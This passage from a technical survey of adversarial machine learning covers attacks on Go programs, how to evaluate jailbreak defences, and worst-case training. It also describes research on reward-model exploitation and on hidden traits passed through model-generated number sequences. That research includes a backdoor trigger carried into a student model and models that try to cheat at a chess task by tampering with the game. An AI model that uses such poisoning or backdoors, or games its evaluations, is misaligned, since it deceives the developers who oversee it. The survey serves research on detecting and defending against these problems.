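The board game Go offers a cleaner test of whether a system that performs well on average also performs well in the worst case. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The same strategy worked against two other strong programs, ELF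 OpenGo and Leela Zero. Researchers at DeepMind independently exploited their own replica of AlphaZero, the program whose method KataGo follows.

The attack beat KataGo even though Go programs are trained to resist an opponent, which might be expected to make them unusually hard to exploit. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move, which should catch some of its network's mistakes. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when the search reached 10 million steps per move, far more than superhuman play requires.

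A likely reason KataGo is vulnerable is that it learned mostly from games against itself. It became very good at the positions that arise in those games, but positions that are very rare in them contribute almost nothing to the average loss. The attacking program learned to steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

The Go attack uses only legal moves and visible stones, so it involves no imperceptible feature and no perturbation budget. The result therefore supports the claim that average-case training leaves gaps an opponent can find, but not the claim that weak, invisible patterns cause them. The attack also took a lot of computing and many practice games against the target, resources that not every attacker has.

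### Why the tester has to adapt to the defence

Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can be far too high, especially when the defence interferes with the attack's method. PGD follows the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient misleading can stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the defence will search for them differently, so a reliable test needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

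Carlini demonstrates this on a defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers published at a leading security conference. The defended network had 92% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under the attack its designers had used, accuracy on the tested pictures rose to about 100%. That result should have caused alarm, because an attack should never make a classifier more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction in which the attack followed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

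One broken defence proves little about other defences, and Carlini chose this example for effect. But defences are easiest to test on image classifiers, because the attacker's goal is precise, the limit on changes to the image is fixed, and anyone who can train the network can also compute the gradient needed to attack it. If expert reviewers still accepted a broken defence under these conditions, claims about systems that are harder to test deserve more suspicion.

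### Language models have no small budget

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are such systems. For a picture, the tester knows the right label and searches only among changes with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. For a language model, any text could lead to a harmful answer, so researchers usually set no limit on the input. They also lack a precise definition of a successful attack. People disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and non-experts can't reliably tell whether the instructions in it would work.

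The search is also harder because text consists of separate words, which an attacker can't nudge slightly along a gradient like pixel values. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. A tester therefore learns much less when an automated attack on a language model fails than when a PGD attack on an image classifier fails.

Most researchers use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which adds errors of its own. If the true success rate is $s$, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of the successes and raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of the failures, the measured rate is

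$$s\,(1-m) + (1-s)\,f.$$

If the judge misses $m = 20\%$ of successful attacks and wrongly flags $f = 2\%$ of failed ones, a true success rate of 1% appears as 2.8%, and a true rate of 0.1% appears as 2.1%. A tenfold improvement in the defence would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. And if a defender filters answers with the same model that later serves as the judge, the defence will get a perfect score whatever it lets through.

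Language models may be easier to defend than image classifiers. Rando and colleagues report the view that stopping one kind of behaviour in every context may be simpler than classifying every picture correctly, because the model can refuse any doubtful request. An attacker also has far fewer choices with text than with a picture that has a million continuous values. Carlini accepts that this could make defence easier, but doubts that anyone could tell whether a defence had worked.

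The 2026 results of Angell and colleagues support that doubt. They found that ordinary rewordings of a harmful request could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. These rewordings are the nearest equivalent of a small perturbation because they mean the same thing to a person, but there is no norm for bounding their size.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

An attacker can also act earlier, on the data from which a model learns. Reviewers can reject training examples that look wrong, but some data carry information that nobody can find by reading them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits. Their fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the main experiment:

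1. Instruct a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the replies.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 that had been trained to write insecure code and became broadly hostile as a side effect. Its student gave hostile or harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

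For squared error, a short calculation explains why this can happen. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training move it by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its output on any input then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output moves by

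$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the input, the student never moves against the teacher's direction and almost always moves partly along it. If the teacher had taken a gradient step to lower some loss, the student's step will usually lower that loss too. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. The calculation requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, because a student that started elsewhere would have a different $J$. It covers only one small step and doesn't establish whether the effect will be large enough to notice.

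### How a hidden trait differs from a non-robust feature

Networks can learn from both the number sequences and the relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues, even though both look meaningless or wrong to people. The non-robust features in the pictures carry information about the world. The perturbation on a picture of a cat marked "ship" contains patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships, so networks with different architectures can learn from it. The number sequences instead carry information about the teacher, and don't predict anything about owls. Cloud and colleagues found that students built on a different base model did not reliably acquire the trait, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

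Putting the numbers in the model's prompt, without any training, had no effect. The definition of a non-robust feature also depends on what a small change to the input does, and no such change is involved here. The two phenomena may still share a cause inside the network. If the directions that store "owl" overlap with directions that affect the choice of numbers, training on the numbers could strengthen both, the same kind of interference that superposition produces.

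### Whether the training method creates the effect

In 2026, two groups traced the effect to details of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Most researchers who fine-tune open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The student picked up the teacher's preference only weakly at very low ranks. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student named the wolf in 50.4%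 of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training. Without that introduction, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. Instructions that didn't correspond to such a direction failed to transfer. They too saw the effect only with low-rank training, and only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Under plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the signal.

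Later work suggests that the word "artifact" is too strong. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on number sequences with Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images. Of 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated photographs as slightly more like their teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between pictures of that thing and pictures of others. When a student whose teacher favoured cats supplied the text encoding for an image generator, the share of cats among pictures of "my favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Favourite colours and art styles hardly showed up in the generated pictures.

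In that study, cat students whose language model had been trained in full also produced more cats, and the effect on answer probabilities declined little up to rank 256. The study used a different model and different measures from Nief and colleagues, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

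Student models also learn something less specific than the word "trait" suggests. At least for cats, they seem to have learned the teacher's topic but mostly not its opinion. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%). The original model did so 8% of the time.

### What an attacker could do with it

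In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to what an attacker might want. They gave a teacher model a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) that made it answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task that could be won only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

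Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions also transferred a skill. When the teacher had learned to count letters, the student's accuracy at counting them rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering direction found reached only 48.8%, so one direction doesn't explain everything that transfers. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, transferred only if the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as the words it produced.

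The signal is useful to an attacker because no filter that reads the data can remove it. Many developers build on the same few open models, which makes the requirement for a shared base model easier to meet. But these students trained on little or nothing except the teacher's output. An attacker who plants text on the web controls only a small part of a model's training data, and these experiments don't show that the effect survives when the planted text is mixed with so much other data. The effect is also sensitive to rank and wording, so an attacker can't rely on it. It may still happen by accident, since companies often train new models on the output of older ones.

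Defenders have some options that don't involve reading the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes penalising the student for drifting from the original model early in training. In models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this greatly reduced the transfer and kept much of the improvement on the intended task. Amjith and colleagues looked for the trait in the student's weight changes. Their method ranked the right word first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all 30. It worked less well when the teacher's trait was hatred of something, and ranked words such as "coward" and "stressful" first.

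### Reward models as targets

Training one model can amount to a search for errors in another, even when nobody intends an attack. To train a language model on human preferences, developers often first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, by lowering its average error on answers that people have rated. They then adjust the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This pushes the policy towards any answers that score well, including those that the reward model overrates.

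Suppose that the reward model is right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 but wrongly gives its highest score to the other one. A policy that writes a single answer produces such an error 0.01% of the time. If a search picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the chance that it picks an error is $1-(1-10^{-4})^n$, which is 1% for 100 answers, 63% for 10,000 and practically 100% for 100,000.

The FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many AI safety methods are vulnerable because they rely on a helper, a second model that trains or checks the main one. FAR.AI expected helpers to have exploitable errors, as all other learned systems seem to, and rated the risk highest where training directly rewards the main model for a high score from the helper. Learning from human demonstrations carries less risk because it rewards imitation, and so does using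 a helper only for a final check, because the main model then has little opportunity for trial and error. FAR.AI's subjective estimate in 2023 was a 20% chance that somebody solves the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it happens afterwards and a 35% chance that it never does.

One reply is that the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy gives. If the policy starts to exploit an error, people will see the bad answers in the next round of rating, and retraining on the new ratings will correct the reward model. An exploitable reward model would then require extra human labour but do no lasting harm. This reply is convincing as long as people recognise the bad answers, see them soon enough, and can rate answers as fast as the policy finds errors. The amount of labour depends on whether each error needs its own correction or one correction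 fixes many related errors.

Developers also add a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the faulty answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under $\pi_0$ and score $5\beta$ higher than all others, their probability rises to 1.5%. A gap of $9.2\beta$ raises it to 50%, and a gap of $15\beta$ to 99.7%. A strong penalty keeps errors rare but limits how much the policy can improve. That limit may be acceptable when training only brings out abilities the model already has, but much less so when training must teach new ones.

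Two recent experiments bear on the argument indirectly. In the chess task of Dubiński and colleagues, a Qwen model that had not been trained to cheat tried to do so in 10.9% of games, so a model can try to exploit a flawed test of success without encouragement. But the score came from the game software, not a learned reward model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, penalties from a learned judge almost eliminated their agents' habit of searching the web in response to an irrelevant cue. Training against a fallible model worked in this case, but the run was short, at 1,000 questions, and gave the agents little chance to find the judge's mistakes.

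### Managing the risk without a robust model

If robust models cost accuracy, an organisation may do better to make attacks rare or unprofitable. Raff and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds and that the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two break even when

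$$z = pA.$$

If attacks make up 1% of inputs, a standard classifier that is 95% accurate on normal inputs and fails on every attack is right 94.05% of the time. A robust classifier is worth having only if it is at least that accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Real robust classifiers still fail under many attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard one on clean pictures and 70.9 points more accurate under attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust network is the better choice only when attacks make up more than about 6% of inputs, which is true for few classifiers. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm, that threshold falls to about one input in 1,600. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude,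 for instance when a lender loses money to organised fraud, so their advice depends heavily on a ratio that each organisation has to estimate for itself.

Their alternatives mostly lower $p$. An organisation can require a verified account or a payment before it gives predictions, add hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy, and watch for customers whose queries make no sense for their stated purpose. Labelling a random sample of inputs by hand puts an upper limit on how common successful attacks are. If 3,000 checks find no successful attacks, such attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of inputs.

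They also suggest retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. This may help less than they hope, because Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples also fool networks trained on separate data. They recommend digitally signing training data to reveal whether anyone has altered an example or its label. A signature wouldn't expose a hidden trait in number sequences, because nobody has altered them. But it could record which model produced the sequences, which Cloud and colleagues recommend checking.

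Raff and colleagues consider these measures insufficient, and robust models necessary, when attackers can take the product home and study it, as with antivirus software, or when thieves have already stolen the model or its data. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that hardening a learned antivirus system against deception makes it worse at detecting new malware. Governments, banks and companies that supply models to others also face determined attackers. As an organisation closes the easier routes, fooling the model may become the easiest one left, so Raff and colleagues advise even companies that don't need a robust model now to plan for one.

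## Training for the worst case and what it costs

An organisation that can't keep attackers away from its classifier needs a classifier that withstands attacks, and most researchers build one by adversarial training. Like group DRO, this method trains for the worst case, but it looks for that case among small changes to each picture instead of among groups. It therefore needs a limit on the size of those changes, called a perturbation budget, but no group or cluster labels.

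### An attack inside every training step

Mądry and colleagues divide the problem into an inner search for harmful changes and an outer update of the parameters. For each small batch of training pictures, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each picture.
2. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss, while the parameters stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered pictures.
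4. Move the parameters against this gradient, discard the altered pictures and take the next batch.

Each update to the network also changes which alterations to the pictures are most harmful, so the algorithm has to attack every batch afresh. The third step treats the altered pictures as fixed, even though they depend on the network. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst alteration then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the worst alteration. In practice, the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

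The attack also changes which features gain weight. In the simple classifier of cats and dogs, the push on a feature's weight changes from $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ to $\mathbb{E}[y f(x+\delta)]$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's change. If the attacker can reverse the feature within the budget, the push becomes negative, which is why the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem got no weight under the worst-case loss. Features that the attacker can't reverse keep gaining weight, even if they are faint.

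The inner search has to be thorough. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large budget, the networks learned to resist the narrow set of changes that this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, because a boundary that stays outside a box around each picture is more complicated than one that only separates the pictures. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks gave every picture the same label after training against PGD, although standard training could make them accurate.

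According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual 10-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. "Fast" methods need less, but they are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that suffered this in half its runs, and a safeguard that prevented it in all four runs on CIFAR-10. With the safeguard, the method reached 50.45% robust accuracy on a small ResNet18, about half a percentage point above the best earlier fast method. Only a multi-step method did better in the same comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

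### Current records and the accuracy they give up

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table's last column averages over all the robust models in each row, comparing each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes.

| Pictures and budget | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost, similar architecture |
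|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.78% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy robust training loses, because that model usually has a better architecture too. The last column is a fairer but rough comparison with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. For about half the models, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a similar one. With exact matches only, the average losses are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Even these pairs may differ in their training recipes and data.

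Training for the worst case now reduces clean accuracy less than it once did. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than the AutoAttack used today. The current record holder has higher accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack. But its clean accuracy is still below the 95.2% that the 2017 network reached with standard training, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about 18 of every 100 pictures that it classifies correctly without an attack. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so either progress on this benchmark has been slow compared with most of AI, or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

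### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues makes a loss of accuracy unavoidable in their artificial problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real pictures are different because the classes lie far apart. For every picture in four datasets, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single value:

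| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture | Smallest distance between training pictures | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't make pictures from two different classes identical, even by changing both.

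A short proof turns separation into a classifier. Suppose any two possible pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible pictures of class $i$. Score each class by

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. An unaltered picture has distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a change smaller than $r$, it is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

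The proof requires the set of all possible pictures of a class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances between the pictures they had, not between whole distributions. The artificial problem would pass their test too, even though no classifier for it is both highly accurate and robust. If we drew 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features, any two examples of opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because with so many noisy numbers, two inputs almost always differ greatly in at least one of them. Separation at the budget of 0.06 requires a distance of only 0.12.

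They also reply that the theorem needs a budget of at least twice the lean, while usual budgets are much smaller than the separation between classes. But the lean of one faint feature is a different quantity from the distance between two pictures, so photographs in classes that are 0.212 apart may well contain patterns that lean by less than 0.031.

People are better evidence that something close to an accurate and robust classifier exists, because they label photographs accurately and the perturbations that fool standard networks rarely affect them. How close they come depends on the attack's budget. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 and had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. They averaged 25 percentage points lower accuracy on these than on the unaltered versions. If people got all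 the other attacked pictures right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because people could no longer clearly recognise the labelled class in them. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the network. Changes within the usual budget are therefore sometimes perceptible. An attacker can fool a standard network with changes that look like noise, but fooling a robust network within the same budget sometimes involves making a blurry horse look like a different animal. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

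Three colleagues are a small sample, and nobody had optimised the attacks specifically against them. Still, 90% is well above the current record of about 75%. This is evidence that the trade-off for photographs need not be as severe as it is today, though it doesn't show that networks could become robust without losing any accuracy.

### Existing is easier than learning

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust on its training pictures than on new ones. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, one such network correctly classified about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised accuracy on attacked test pictures from 48.6% to 52.3% when combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against stability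 under attack. It made almost no difference when combined with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

A shortage of data could explain this. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a family of problems in which a perfect robust classifier exists and a perfect fragile one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an impossible amount of data. For $n$ training examples, each input has $d = \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 7$ numbers. The first $d-1$ are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to each combination of them. The last number is

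$$x_d = \delta\,\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. Its sign gives the label, so a classifier can be perfect by reading it alone, but an attacker can erase it with a change of size $\delta$. A robust classifier has to know $\phi$, and because $\phi$ is arbitrary, seeing the label of one combination says nothing about any other.

With 50,000 training examples, each example has 23 numbers, and the first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a classifier without access to the last number can only guess, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

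Photographs aren't arbitrary in this way, since pictures of cats resemble each other. But Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the pictures vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on through all 3,072 dimensions. Then they kept only some of these components and trained networks on what was left:

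| Components kept | Share of the variation | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | about 2% | about 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | about 39% |

The last third of the components contains almost none of the variation, yet a standard network using only those components still does four times as well as guessing. The components with the most variation are hard to disturb with a small change, but they predict new pictures poorly. When Prach and Lampert kept components 1–16 and 513–3,072 and dropped 17–512, standard training reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. This test finds weak predictive directions in the data without any attack, unlike the definition of a non-robust feature that Nakkiran called vacuous.

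They also found that doubling the number of training pictures raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points, while training for longer helped much less.

### More data, larger models and longer reasoning

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers now generate more with image models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on synthetic sets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic synthetic pictures it has the form

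$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The formula recommended smaller networks and more data than earlier record holders had used. Following it, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy with 500 million pictures, the record until MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, raised it to 75.28%.

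The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about what people scored in the human study, and that reaching this level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The details of this extrapolation deserve little trust because it spans nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the methods of 2024, and they conclude that better algorithms matter more than scale.

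More data also makes models trained without any attacks more robust, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. On the paper's fitted line for data, going from the smallest dataset to the largest reduces attack success only from about 36% to 23%. Larger models also tended to have more data, so even this reduction includes some of the benefit of model size. Data quality mattered as well. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

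These attacks were visible masks, changes of style, blur and similar alterations. They had no set limit on the size of the change and did not use the model's gradient, so the results provide little evidence about whether scale removes the faint patterns that PGD exploits.

A model can also use more computation when it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less with altered images, where the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model that doesn't read the altered image properly.

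To test this, they used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered an image with a budget of 16/255 to make the model repeat an insult written in it. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to ignore text in the image. The attacker's loss is higher when the insult is less probable:

| Adversarial training | Attacker's loss after 300 steps, no instruction | Attacker's loss after 300 steps, with instruction |
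|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. The results are averages of two runs, but a larger reasoning model behaved similarly. It gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. On this evidence, extra computation when a model is used adds to the protection from robust training but can't replace it, at least for images.

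### Whether robust networks see what people see

If adversarial training removes the patterns that people can't see, a robust network should rely on the ones they can. Some evidence supports this. When McDonald and colleagues attacked the robust LLaVA to make it call a football a cube, the attack redrew the ball with a boxier shape, whereas attacks on the standard version looked like noise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence, including experiments in which images optimised to change a robust network's answer also changed people's answers. In earlier work on digits and CIFAR-10, when a robust and a standard network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one.

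Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks still agree with people on images that the networks classify differently from each other. For each pair among four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched for images that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". To keep the images natural enough for people to judge, they searched only among the outputs of an image generator. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for 168 images, giving ten judgments for each of 1,008 images.

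On the images built to expose it, each network predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The majority judgment of the other nine people predicted each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The two networks give opposite answers on each image, so any person agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore has to be 50%, and that average alone doesn't show that the networks did badly. One network could still have scored 85% if its categories had matched people's, with the others scoring lower. None did, so the result shows that no network in the group was close to human.

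The gap is easier to measure with networks that the images weren't designed to expose. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more. The experiment included no standard networks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that robust networks are more human-like than standard ones. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training images, and many of the test images were further away.

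Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at regions that are further away still. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. From many such images they estimated in how many dimensions the set varies, using the variances $\lambda_j$ along its principal components:

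$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This number is 3,072 if the images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary along a single line. It was about 10 for real photographs of one class, about 3,060 for the images a standard network accepted, and about 250 for those the most robust networks accepted. Across 18 networks, those with lower numbers tended to have higher robust accuracy. Nearly all the accepted images looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest numbers, were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

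Salvatore and colleagues propose that the high dimension causes the fragility, because a set that fills nearly all of image space is close to every picture. The measurement can't quite establish this. The search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, and a fragile network confidently labels it after a tiny change, so the resulting images keep almost all the variation of the noise. The high dimension and the short distance may therefore both measure the same fragility. The comparison with people is better supported, because even the most robust networks confidently label a great deal of noise as animals and vehicles, which no person would do.

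### What a certificate guarantees

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors. A certified defence provides a proof, for a given picture, that no change up to a stated size can alter the network's answer. Prach and Lampert describe two kinds of certified defence.

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change. Their designers build every layer so that the distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two inputs:

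$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le \|x - x'\|_2.$$

An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can then do the most damage by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ each, which closes the gap by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. If the top score leads by more than that, the attacker can't change the answer, and checking this takes a single pass through the network. At the common budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, the required lead is 0.2. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with different loss functions and could get either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy. So the limits on the layers don't hold accuracy down.

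Randomised smoothing can wrap any classifier. It adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture many times and returns the most common answer. If the two most common answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the result. When $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, this is about $2.3\sigma$, the same distance that the formula of Ford and colleagues gives for a 1% error rate under noise. Their formula assumed a flat boundary, but the guarantee for the smoothed classifier holds whatever the shape of the boundary. With $\sigma = 1/8$, the guaranteed distance is 0.29. To guarantee 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10, the top answer would need a probability of about 99.997%. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Since the probabilities come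 from sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it usually takes several thousand predictions per picture.

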